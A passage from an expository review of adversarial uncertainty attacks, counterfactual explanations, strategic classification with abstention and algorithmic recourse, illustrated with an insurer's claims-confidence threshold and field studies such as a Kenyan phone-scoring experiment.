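They then mixed 600 of these pictures with 900 from a related data set that the models hadn't trained on. Without an attack, the models rejected the unfamiliar pictures first, as they should. As the attack on the unfamiliar pictures grew stronger, the models started to reject the familiar ones first. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a network trained on handwritten digits. Lowering the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar images was harder than raising uncertainty, but after the attack its accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold.

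Attackers can also cause overconfidence without trying to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three standard attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attacks were designed only to cause wrong answers, and changed each pixel by at most 1 level in 255. On most of the 16 data sets, they lowered both accuracy and the model's reported uncertainty.

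Most of these attacks need access to the model's internals to find which small change lowers uncertainty fastest. A claimant doesn't have that access, but the insurer's app does. When the app gives her advice, it runs that search for her and gives her the result.

### How far the defences have got

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers to the altered inputs. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also protects the model's uncertainty estimates. They attacked 23 publicly available adversarially trained models, trying both to raise and to lower their confidence. Fifteen of the models were for CIFAR-10 and eight were for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

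Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Let *z* be the true probability of one class, and *β* the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's probability. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads a model to report *z*. Adversarial training leads it to report

*α* = *z* − *β*(2*z* − 1).

If *z* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.1, the model reports 0.82. It has become underconfident, so an attacker has to raise its confidence by more to reach any given score.

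The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Before any attack, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident on average. After the overconfidence attack, only nine were overconfident, though in the worst of them confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points. The underconfidence attack lowered confidence even further relative to accuracy in 22 of the 23 models.

Part of this protection is only a safety margin, and it would add to the insurer's costs. With the numbers above, a claim that deserves 90% scores 82% and goes to an adjuster. The insurer could rescale the scores so that 82% reads as 90% again, but that would remove the margin. Attacks also disrupted how the models ranked cases, which rescaling can't repair. For six of the models, Ledda and colleagues measured how often an unfamiliar picture received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. In five, an attack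 on pictures from unfamiliar but similar classes cut this from 82–84% to 64–68%. In the sixth, it fell from 84% to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Later work is also less reassuring than the averages. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) found that attacks aimed at entropy exploited poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust to standard attacks. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared several kinds of adversarial training under the same conditions, and found that some made models harder to fool but worse at recognising their own errors. Under a strong attack, three of the best earlier methods could accept only 18%, 23% and 26% of pictures if the risk of error was to stay at 5%. (That attack aims at wrong answers, so one aimed at confidence might do more damage.)

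Sournac and colleagues propose a defence that does better on both counts. Their network reports an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalises it when an attack shifts those amounts. Averaged over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier compromise, and their main measure of undetected error fell from 7.68 to 6.52. They also prove that an attack that can move the uncertainty by only a limited amount can't change the decision to accept or reject a case that is further than that from the threshold. This doesn't help the insurer much, because a claimant who games the model will usually start just below the threshold, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

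### How alike are counterfactuals and adversarial examples?

The resemblance is older than research on confidence. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, studied it for decisions such as loans. The standard method for finding a counterfactual minimises

(*f*(*x*′) − *s*)² + *λ* *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f* is the model's score, *s* the target and *λ* the weight on distance. Suppose the model is roughly linear near the input, with weights *w*, and the score is short of the target by *m*. The formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues derive for the best change then simplifies to

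*δ* = *m* *w* / (*λ* + ‖*w*‖²).

As *λ* approaches zero, this becomes *m* *w* / ‖*w*‖². DeepFool, a well-known attack, takes exactly this step when the target is the boundary between two classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different value of *λ* for exact agreement, but it doesn't satisfy their formula. For other values of *λ*, they prove an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the adversarial example, and the bound tightens as the input gets closer to the target.

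Advice and an attack can still be the same calculation when the search is restricted to realistic inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare a counterfactual method that searches an autoencoder's codes, much as CLUE does, with an attack that searches for "natural" adversarial examples. If both use the same generator and are allowed to change every feature, they solve the same problem.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on real data about income, bail and credit. For each case, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured the correlation between the rankings. The best-matched pairs, in which both methods searched the features directly or both searched codes, had average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Mixed pairs mostly fell between 0.63 and 0.86. The design favoured agreement because the counterfactual methods could change any feature, including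 ones that no applicant can alter, and because the "adversarial examples" only had to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one, whether or not the new prediction was wrong.

Still, the algebra applies to confidence almost unchanged, because *s* can be the score that corresponds to 90% confidence just as well as the boundary between two classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers are "tricking their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations", and an insurer that gives advice on raising a model's confidence should ask the same question.

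### Does the true label separate them?

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) accepts that one calculation can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but denies that they are the same thing. His main argument is about an imaginary classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is the closest to a given picture of a 3. But nobody can fool it, so it has no adversarial examples. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. In his loan example, an applicant could get the loan either by earning €5,000 more a year and paying off a debt or by claiming to own two more pets than she does, and only the second would be a trick.

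This also explains why the problem is worst with images. Real pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the nearest input with a different label is probably unlike anything the model was trained on, and the model's label for it is probably wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, warn that standard methods for image counterfactuals tend to produce adversarial examples. They search a smaller space of realistic images instead, and call their method "Counterfactual Attacks".

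Freiesleben's second, less important distinction is how close the new input must be to the original. A counterfactual must be the closest input that gets a different answer, because a more distant one may include changes that didn't affect the answer. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes.

Neither distinction works well for confidence. Freiesleben's distance standard would class δ-CLUE with the attacks because it accepts any input within its radius. Yet a claims intermediary who wants the smallest change that raises confidence past 90% would look for the closest input, as an honest adviser would.

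Using the true label is a better idea, though it needs reworking. Freiesleben's definitions of both terms require the model's answer to change, but the answer stays "valid" when the driver's claim goes from 70% to 92%. Suppose we drop that requirement and ask only whether the final answer is wrong. Ten drivers at 70% add the words "third party" to their descriptions, and all ten reach 92%. Seven of the claims are valid, so only three of the ten identical changes would count as adversarial. The test could also misclassify honest disclosure. If a driver sends a genuine invoice that properly raises her claim to 92%, there is still an 8% chance that the claim is invalid, and if it is, sending the invoice would count as an attack.

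For confidence, the difference between advice and an attack is whether the change raises the true probability as much as it raises the score. The counterpart to Freiesleben's perfect classifier would be a model that always reported the true probability, even for inputs that people had altered to influence it. An app could still advise users on how to raise their scores under such a model, but nobody could mount an overconfidence attack. But a true probability, unlike a true label, can't be checked one case at a time. An auditor would need to collect many claims altered in the same way and find out how many were valid.

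Freiesleben also suggests recognising adversarial examples without labels, by treating them as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly sway the prediction. This suits confidence better, as long as evidence doesn't count as irrelevant. For example, a photograph of a dent is evidence of a collision because the collision caused the dent, even though the photograph played no part in causing the collision.

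### An example with two features

Suppose a model scores claims on two features. One, *a*, is checkable evidence, such as an itemised invoice. The other, *b*, is a formatting cue, such as headings in the description, which happened to go with valid claims in the training data but no longer says anything about them. The model works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that 50% is 0 and 90% is about 2.20. It reports

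*a* + 2*b* − 1,

but the true log-odds are *a* − 1.

A claim with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gets a score of 50%, which happens to be correct. To reach 90%, the reported log-odds must rise by 2.20. The best way to raise them depends on how the program measures distance.

| Change that brings the score to 90% | Added to *a* | Added to *b* | True chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest (smallest sum of changes) | 0 | 1.10 | 50% |
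| Smallest in a straight line | 0.44 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Smallest by the largest single change | 0.73 | 0.73 | 68% |
| Evidence only | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

The sparsest change, the kind CLUE favours, alters only the cue, which has the larger weight, and leaves the true chance the same. On the costs assumed earlier, the insurer then pays automatically at an expected loss of $500, when a review would have cost $100. The straight-line change comes from the formula *m* *w* / ‖*w*‖², with weights of 1 and 2, and is the step DeepFool would take if its target were 90%. The third row uses the distance measure usual in attacks on images, and it raises the true chance more than either of the first two does. So the fact that a calculation comes from the literature on explanations is no evidence that its results are honest.

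Changing the evidence alone would justify the score, but it takes twice as large a change as changing the cue. No general-purpose measure of distance can be relied on to select the change in evidence, because neither the advice nor the attack includes the true log-odds in its objective.

Antorán and colleagues devised a test that can catch this. They train a generative model on real data and treat it as the truth, then train the prediction network on artificial data drawn from it. They then check whether CLUE's suggested inputs are less uncertain according to the generative model as well as the network. A change that merely exploits a flaw in the network fails, as the change to *b* alone would. But the test requires knowing the process that generated the data, which an insurer doesn't know for live claims.

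Another approach is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals while a model is still learning. It trains the model to resist the half-finished ones, which it treats as adversarial examples, and penalises the model when the finished ones differ from real members of the target class. This made the counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the models more resistant to adversarial examples. The training also makes the model less sensitive to any feature that the developer marks as one people can't change, such as age.

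Altmeyer and colleagues worked with changes of class, not confidence, but a developer could try marking *b* in the same way. If training cut the weight on *b* from 2 to 0.5, the sparsest change that brought the model's confidence to 90% would alter only the evidence, and the true chance would also reach 90%. The straight-line change would raise the true chance to 85%.

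## How do people respond when a confidence threshold decides their case?

An app can calculate which change would bring a claim to 90% confidence, but each claimant decides whether to make it, weighing its drawbacks against the benefit of passing the threshold. An insurer that foresees this may want to set a different threshold. Game theorists have modeled both choices precisely, and several studies show how closely people's behavior matches the models.

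### The game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the standard model with an example about school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are fairly cheap, so parents who know the number matters can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the institution, which publishes a classifier *f* that labels every possible input 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant stands for the people Jury classifies. She sees *f* and may change her features. As in the trade-off described earlier, she maximises the classifier's output minus the cost of the change.

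Going from "reject" to "accept" raises *f* from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. A rejected person therefore moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays where she is. Someone Jury already accepts has no reason to move. Jury's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, where each person's correct label is determined by their original features.

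Jury moves first and can't change the rule afterwards, so it can choose a rule with people's responses in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Suppose a school wants children whose parents own more than 100 books, a place is worth $500 to a family, and a book costs $10. If the school asks for 100 books, every family with more than 50 will buy any it still needs. If it asks for 150, only families with more than 100 will do so, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But a family with 120 books, which the school wanted all along, now has to buy 30 more just to qualify.

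In the book example, the cost of a move depends only on the difference in value between the two positions. For costs of roughly this kind, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still defines strategic classification as this game.

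### Adding abstention

Jury has to accept or reject everyone. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, let the institution abstain as well, which brings the game much closer to the insurer's position. The institution announces a classifier *f*, which is now 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and an abstention rule *r*, which is 1 where the model decides and 0 where it abstains. A person with true features *x* then chooses which features *z* to show, maximising

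*f*(*z*) *r*(*z*) − *γ* · dist(*z*, *x*),

where *γ* sets how expensive it is to move. She gains 1 if the model accepts her without abstaining, and nothing otherwise. In the simplest version, the institution loses 1 for every mistake and a smaller amount, *c*, for every abstention.

Their main theorem says that for any fixed classifier, any population and any *c*, the best abstention rule leaves the institution no worse off than if it couldn't abstain. This is true because the institution can choose never to abstain, and people respond to that rule exactly as they would if abstention didn't exist. The guarantee is weak, because the institution can find the best rule only if it knows how far people are able to move. It also doesn't cover a threshold chosen for some other reason, such as the insurer's 90%, which was based on the costs of review and error without considering gaming.

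Alkarmi and colleagues work through a case with a single feature, spread evenly across the population from −2 to 2. People above zero are qualified, and the classifier accepts anyone who shows zero or more. Its confidence is the distance from zero, and it abstains when that distance is below a threshold *T*. Moving along the feature lowers a person's payoff by the square of the distance moved. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, so nobody moves further than 1, and each abstention lowers the institution's payoff by 0.2.

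| Threshold *T* | Who moves up to *T* | Wrongly accepted | Left for a human | Institution's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People from −1 to 0 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | People from −0.5 to 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | People from −0.25 to 0.75 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 0.0875 |
| 1 | People from 0 to 1 | 0% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | People from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0% | 50% | 0.10 |

With no threshold, everyone between −1 and 0 moves to 0, and the institution wrongly accepts a quarter of the population. A threshold of 0.5 is meant to send everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 to a human, but all of them can reach 0.5, so they move there and nobody is left in the abstention band. A manager who checked the records would find no cases below the confidence threshold and no queue for review, even though one decision in eight was a wrongful acceptance.

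At a threshold of 1, even the best-placed unqualified person would gain nothing overall by moving far enough to be accepted, so the unqualified stay where they are. The model abstains on those between −1 and 0, and the only loss comes from reviewing them. Raising the threshold further only adds reviews, including reviews of qualified people.

In this example, if an abstention costs less than half as much as a mistake, the best threshold equals the distance people can move. For the insurer described earlier, a review costs $100 and an invalid payment costs $1,000, so *c* is 0.1. Its best threshold would also be 1, and its loss would be 0.025.

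This accuracy burdens the qualified people between 0 and 1, who are half of all qualified people. Without a threshold, the model would have accepted them as they were. Now they have to move up to 1, which on average uses up a third of what acceptance is worth. The total burden of moving is the same in every row of the table, because a quarter of the population always moves, by distances that range evenly from 0 to 1, but the threshold changes who bears it. Alkarmi and colleagues call abstention a deterrent to manipulation, but they count only the moves of unqualified people, which do fall to zero at a threshold of 1.

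Abstention can even increase total movement if moving is easy. If people could move by up to 3 instead of 1, the best threshold would be 2, the highest possible. Half as many unqualified people would move as without a threshold, but they would move 2.5 on average instead of 1, so their total movement would rise by a quarter. Once people can move by more than 4, anyone can reach any threshold and abstention achieves nothing. A software agent that rewrites claims for almost nothing would bring the insurer closer to that situation.

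### What the model leaves out

Alkarmi and colleagues deliberately rule out honest improvement. In their model, people can change how they look to the classifier but not whether they are qualified, an assumption that causal accounts of improvement drop. The model also leaves out disclosure. A change in how someone looks can still be informative because it takes effort. At a threshold of 1, only qualified people find that effort worthwhile, so anyone who shows a 1 is qualified. Economists call this signalling, and it stops working when the change becomes easy for everyone.

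The model also assigns an abstention no value to the person, just like a rejection. That is wrong for the driver, since an adjuster will pay her claim if it is valid. Suppose that the human reviewer is always right and that the delay reduces the value of acceptance to a qualified person by a tenth. At a threshold of 1, a qualified person would move only if she were within about 0.32 of it, and would otherwise wait for the review. Reviews would rise from 25% of cases to 42%, and the institution's loss from 0.05 to 0.084. But the total burden on qualified people, including the delay, would fall by about three quarters. Honest claimants therefore have much less reason to game a threshold if abstentions lead to fast and accurate review.

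Abstention also looks better in this example because the institution can set *T* but can't move the classifier's own cut-off from zero. If it could, it would accept people from 1 upwards and reject everyone else, as the school did when it asked for 150 books. Qualified people would move up to 1, unqualified people would stay put, and the institution would make no mistakes and need no reviews. So the gains in the table come from raising the bar for acceptance, and abstention is a less efficient way to do that than moving the cut-off. This is partly because a person's true feature settles whether she is qualified, which leaves no real doubt for a review to resolve. Alkarmi and colleagues also simulated noisy cases, where a human review has some value of its own, and found that the best threshold was consistently higher when people gamed the classifier than when they didn't.

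Everyone in the example can also move equally far. If half the population could move by 0.5 and the other half by 1.5, the average would still be 1, but no threshold would separate the qualified from the unqualified without many human reviews. The best threshold would rise to 1.5, half of all cases would go to a human, and the loss would double to 0.10. Qualified people who could move by 1.5 would all get a quick acceptance, while those between 0 and 1 who could move by only 0.5 would have to wait for a review.

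Finally, people in the model know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this a key assumption throughout the literature, and studies people who have to estimate the classifier from data, such as its decisions about others. A field experiment in Kenya bears directly on how much this knowledge matters.

### The Kenyan experiment

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar app and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations stopped the researchers from lending, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and offered each participant a new challenge every week.

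The first challenges paid people for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. People did more of what the app paid for, but some behaviours were far easier to change than others. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours. The researchers also estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. Some people can therefore reach a threshold more easily than others, which is a practical problem for anyone who sets one.

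Later challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner or intelligent. The payments followed a linear rule with at most three features. Some participants learned only what the app was meant to guess, while others also saw the rule and an earnings calculator. The calculator was a screen of sliders that showed the expected payment for any amount of each behaviour (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix). Much like the driver's app, it let people see how a change would affect the result before they made it.

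Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when the rule was hidden, compared with 75.4% when people could see it. Both groups could earn the same money, so the difference comes from knowing the rule. However, most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Only 14.0% were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant when the rule was hidden, and 16.7% when it was visible.

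The researchers compared two ways of making the rule. The standard way fits data from before people were paid for their behaviour. The robust way uses the measured costs to predict how people will respond, and chooses the weights that will work best once they do. The table gives the typical error in a week's payment (the root mean square, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess).

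| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's by 11%, each compared with that rule's error when it was hidden. Björkegren and colleagues report 9.3% for the robust rule because they measure the increase from the standard rule's error when hidden.

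The robust rule works by reducing the rewards for behaviours that are easy to change. In the researchers' model, a person shifts each behaviour by its weight in the rule divided by a measure of how hard it is to change. The standard rule for guessing income deducted about 0.4 cents for every text sent, which, at the estimated difficulty, would lead an average person to send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted about 0.1 cents, which would lead to only three fewer. If everyone cut their texts by the same number, the institution could add a constant and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls because some people cut their texts more than others, so someone who sends few texts may be either a high earner or good at gaming.

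These results call for some caution, partly because the standard rules were poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the rules had little accuracy to lose when they were disclosed. People also gamed the rules much less than the researchers' model predicted. Based on the measured costs, the model forecast an error of $7.78 for the standard rule after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. Perhaps people find it harder to adjust three behaviours at once than to send more texts for a fixed price. Participants also had no honest way to raise their scores, because sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer.

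The payments had no threshold either. They rose smoothly with the score, so half the change earned about half the benefit. The driver would get nothing for half the change if it left her claim at 80%, below the threshold. A threshold should therefore discourage people far below it and strongly tempt those close to it, but the Kenyan data can't show how strongly.

Institutions that keep a rule secret usually also retrain the model from time to time. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in a day.

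Retraining can fail even if nobody leaks anything. In one of the researchers' simulations, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour cut the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and the rule kept alternating between two bad versions. The robust rule's error was 6.86. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how bad the problem can get, and in other cases the rule does stabilise with retraining.

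### Can people find the best response?

In the game, people who know the rule respond to it perfectly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether real people can. They recruited 100 Americans online and asked each to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system predicted admission from either two or four features, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and a bar chart showed how much each counted. Participants had ten hours to divide among the features. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each further hour by 1.

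When the features counted equally, the best plan was to spread the hours fairly evenly. Unequal weights made the best plan harder to find. Suppose the résumé counts three times as much as the letter. The fifth hour on the résumé is then worth 7.5 (2.5 points times a weight of 3), which is more than the first hour on the letter, worth 5. The ninth hour on the résumé is worth only 3, so the best plan is eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter. This was also the right answer in the study's version with two unequal features.

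| Features | Weights | Participants who found a best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Equal | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Equal | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

With equal weights, 35 of 52 people succeeded, compared with 6 of 48 with unequal weights. The usual mistake was spending too little time on the most important feature. On average, people gave it 2.1 hours too few when there were two unequal features and 4.1 too few when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the relative's LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was wasted. With equal weights, everyone who failed put too much time into the résumé, which had the lower starting score.

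The groups were small, the relative was imaginary, and participants were paid by the hour, so people with their own money at stake might do better. But the gap between equal and unequal weights is large enough that chance or boredom is unlikely to explain it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can lose as well as benefit when people game its rule badly. Someone who misjudges the weights may stop short of the threshold, overshoot it, or not try at all. If this leaves more qualified people than unqualified people below the threshold, the institution does worse than it would if everyone calculated perfectly.

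Claimants' mistakes can also help the institution. In the earlier example with a formatting cue and checkable evidence, the sparsest way to reach 90% was to change only the cue. A claimant who mistakenly split her effort between the two would supply some real evidence.

An app that gives confidence advice would remove many of these mistakes by telling people the best response. Ebrahimi's participants saw the weights but had to work it out themselves, and the Kenyans had sliders but still had to search for it. People who use the app should therefore behave more like the perfectly calculating Contestant than either group did. This is an inference, because the participants were trying to raise a predicted chance of admission or a payment, and neither study gave advice on raising a model's confidence.

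### Gaming a real cut-off

A government programme in Colombia comes closer to the insurer's threshold, because a formula decided which households were eligible for benefits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, summarises a study of the programme by Camacho and Conover. After local officials learned the formula, manipulation of eligibility reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people moving or hiding their assets, and of families borrowing and lending children.

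In the game, the person who changes the features bears the burden of changing them and gets the benefit. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule, and they may have had their own reasons to get households into the programme. A garage that itemises repairs for hundreds of drivers could be in a similar position, since it gains when the insurer pays.

People also respond to hints about a rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. Leaving a television off a form takes almost no effort, unlike buying books or borrowing a child. An app that asked for "a fuller account of the collision" would invite changes that are just as easy to make, so the insurer would need something other than their difficulty to keep invalid claims out.

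When the institution sets a threshold, the game predicts that people will move only as far as the threshold, which would leave a cluster of scores there that an auditor can test for. In the worked case, a quarter of the population ends up at the threshold in every row of the table. With no abstention, none of them is qualified; at 0.5, half are, and at 1, all are. A cluster is therefore good evidence that people have responded to the threshold, but an auditor would still have to check the cases in it to find out how many deserved to pass.

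## When does following the advice make a prediction more reliable?

A claim that has just reached the threshold may have become more likely to be valid, or may only look that way, depending largely on what the claimant was advised to change. Most of the evidence is about recourse in hiring and lending, and only part of it applies to confidence.

### Three kinds of recourse

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose model chooses which applicants to interview for a software engineering job. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The degree is a cause of being qualified, because earning it teaches people software engineering. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, because people who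 program well tend to publish programs. A rejected applicant could get past the model by earning a degree, or by installing a tool that posts trivial changes to GitHub every day.

Three methods of recourse would treat this applicant differently:

| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest profile | The model accepts that profile |
| Causal recourse | The cheapest action | The model will probably accept the person afterwards |
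| Improvement-focused recourse | The cheapest action | The person will probably be qualified afterwards |

Causal recourse counts the knock-on effects of an action, which counterfactual explanations ignore. For example, an applicant who earns a degree will probably also become more active on GitHub, so her score will rise by more than the degree alone would add. But both methods are satisfied once the model says yes. Improvement-focused recourse instead minimises the cost *c*(*x*, *a*) of an action *a* for a person with features *x*, subject to

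P(qualified | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*,

where do(*a*) means that the person takes the action and *t* is a probability that the designer chooses.

In 2022, König and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated people, so they could check who became qualified. In a simulation based on GitHub profiles, the advice from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse was only ever to adjust the profile, and almost nobody who followed it became qualified. The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or more experience, which reliably worked. In another simulation, every feature was a cause, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse then helped too, but only about half the people who followed it became qualified, because its target score was just 50%.

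Improvement-focused recourse is harder to follow and to design. Earning a degree takes far more effort than making a GitHub profile busier, and the designer needs to know which features cause which, but that knowledge is rarely available in practice.

Becoming qualified also doesn't guarantee acceptance, especially when the threshold is high. Suppose that a fraction *γ* of the people who follow the advice become qualified, and that the model is accurate, so their average score is also *γ*. Nobody scores above 1, and those who miss the threshold *t* score at most *t*. The share who pass must therefore be at least

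(*γ* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

If advice makes 95% of the people who follow it qualified, a threshold of 50% guarantees that at least 90% of them are accepted. At the insurer's threshold of 90%, the same advice guarantees only that at least half are accepted. To guarantee 90% acceptance at that threshold, the advice would have to make 99% of the people who follow it qualified.

### What happens when the model is retrained

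Advice to increase GitHub activity can stop working once the model is retrained, as advice to open dummy credit-card accounts did. If enough applicants install the tool, the retrained model learns to ignore activity and rejects the people who followed the advice. The 2022 paper calls a guarantee to honour such advice "a binding commitment to misclassification".

In the 2025 paper, König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if an ideally retrained model would still accept every profile that the original accepted, whatever the mix of old and new applicants in the training data. They prove that advice is performatively valid if, among applicants with identical profiles, knowing who got theirs by following the advice doesn't help predict who is qualified.

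If the features and the outcome have no hidden common causes, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may be to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Or the advice may be to change a cause of the outcome, while the model's decision or the choice of advice depends on an effect.

An invented case shows how the latter can go wrong. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants' levels of autonomy, which the company can't see, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only qualified applicants are active. The model accepts people with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified.

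Now suppose all the rejected applicants get degrees. Their autonomy is at most 0.55, so only the 18% above 0.45 become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the degree holders in the training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to about 48%. A retrained model with a 50% threshold then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

The degree helped, but much less than the record of earlier graduates had led one to expect. A version of improvement-focused recourse based only on the degree's average effect would recommend it. A version that also used each applicant's own record would predict the 18%, and would not recommend the degree if it required at least a 50% chance. König and colleagues also prove that advice to change nothing but causes is always valid if the hidden influences are drawn afresh between applications, or if they enter the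 equations in certain simple ways, such as by addition.

They then simulated retraining in six settings, each with one cause and one effect. Five used invented equations, and the sixth used a model fitted to data on college students' grades. Rejected people followed the advice and made up a third of the data for the new model. The table shows how many percentage points their acceptance rate changed after retraining.

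| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden influences added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, hidden influences multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, hidden influences added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Non-linear, hidden influences multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubed | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

(The figures for causal and improvement-focused recourse are for the versions that use each person's own record.)

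The researchers assigned a lower cost to changing the effect, which led the first two methods to recommend it. The table therefore shows how badly advice to change an effect can fail, although the fourth row shows that it doesn't always fail badly. The table doesn't show how often existing methods give such advice.

Even advice to change the causes of an outcome can fail when places are limited. Jabbari (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that if many applicants improve and the number of places stays the same, the threshold has to rise, and some people who followed the advice will still miss it.

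### Training a model to expect its own advice

A lender could also leave the advice alone and train a model that allows for people's responses to it. In July 2026, Avasarala and colleagues worked this out for a linear model, which gives each applicant the score *w*ᵀ*x*, the sum of her features *x* multiplied by the weights *w*. The recommended action *a* maximises the new score minus the cost of acting:

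*w*ᵀ(*x* + *G*ᵀ*a*) − *a*ᵀ*Ca* / *κ*.

The matrix *G* gives the total effect of acting on each feature, including effects that pass through other features. *C* holds the costs, and a larger *κ* makes every action cheaper. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*a* = (*κ*/2) *C*⁻¹*Gw*.

Suppose the model weights income at 0.2 and savings at 0.4, and each extra unit of income adds 1.5 units of savings. Adding one unit of income then raises the score by 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and adding one unit directly to savings raises it by 0.4. If both actions have a cost of 1 and *κ* is 2, the advice is to add 0.8 units to income and 0.4 to savings.

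The formula no longer includes the applicant's own features, so everyone gets the same advice. It also contains nothing about whether she will repay. The advice would be the same even if savings were correlated with repayment in the old data but didn't cause it.

The program accounts for repayment only when the lender retrains. A second matrix predicts how each action changes the true outcome. In each round, the program works out how people would respond to the current model, adjusts their features and outcomes to match, and fits a new model to the result. It repeats this until the weights stop changing. The model is then stable, meaning it is the best fit to the behaviour it causes. A slower variant adjusts the weights slightly in each round instead of fully refitting them.

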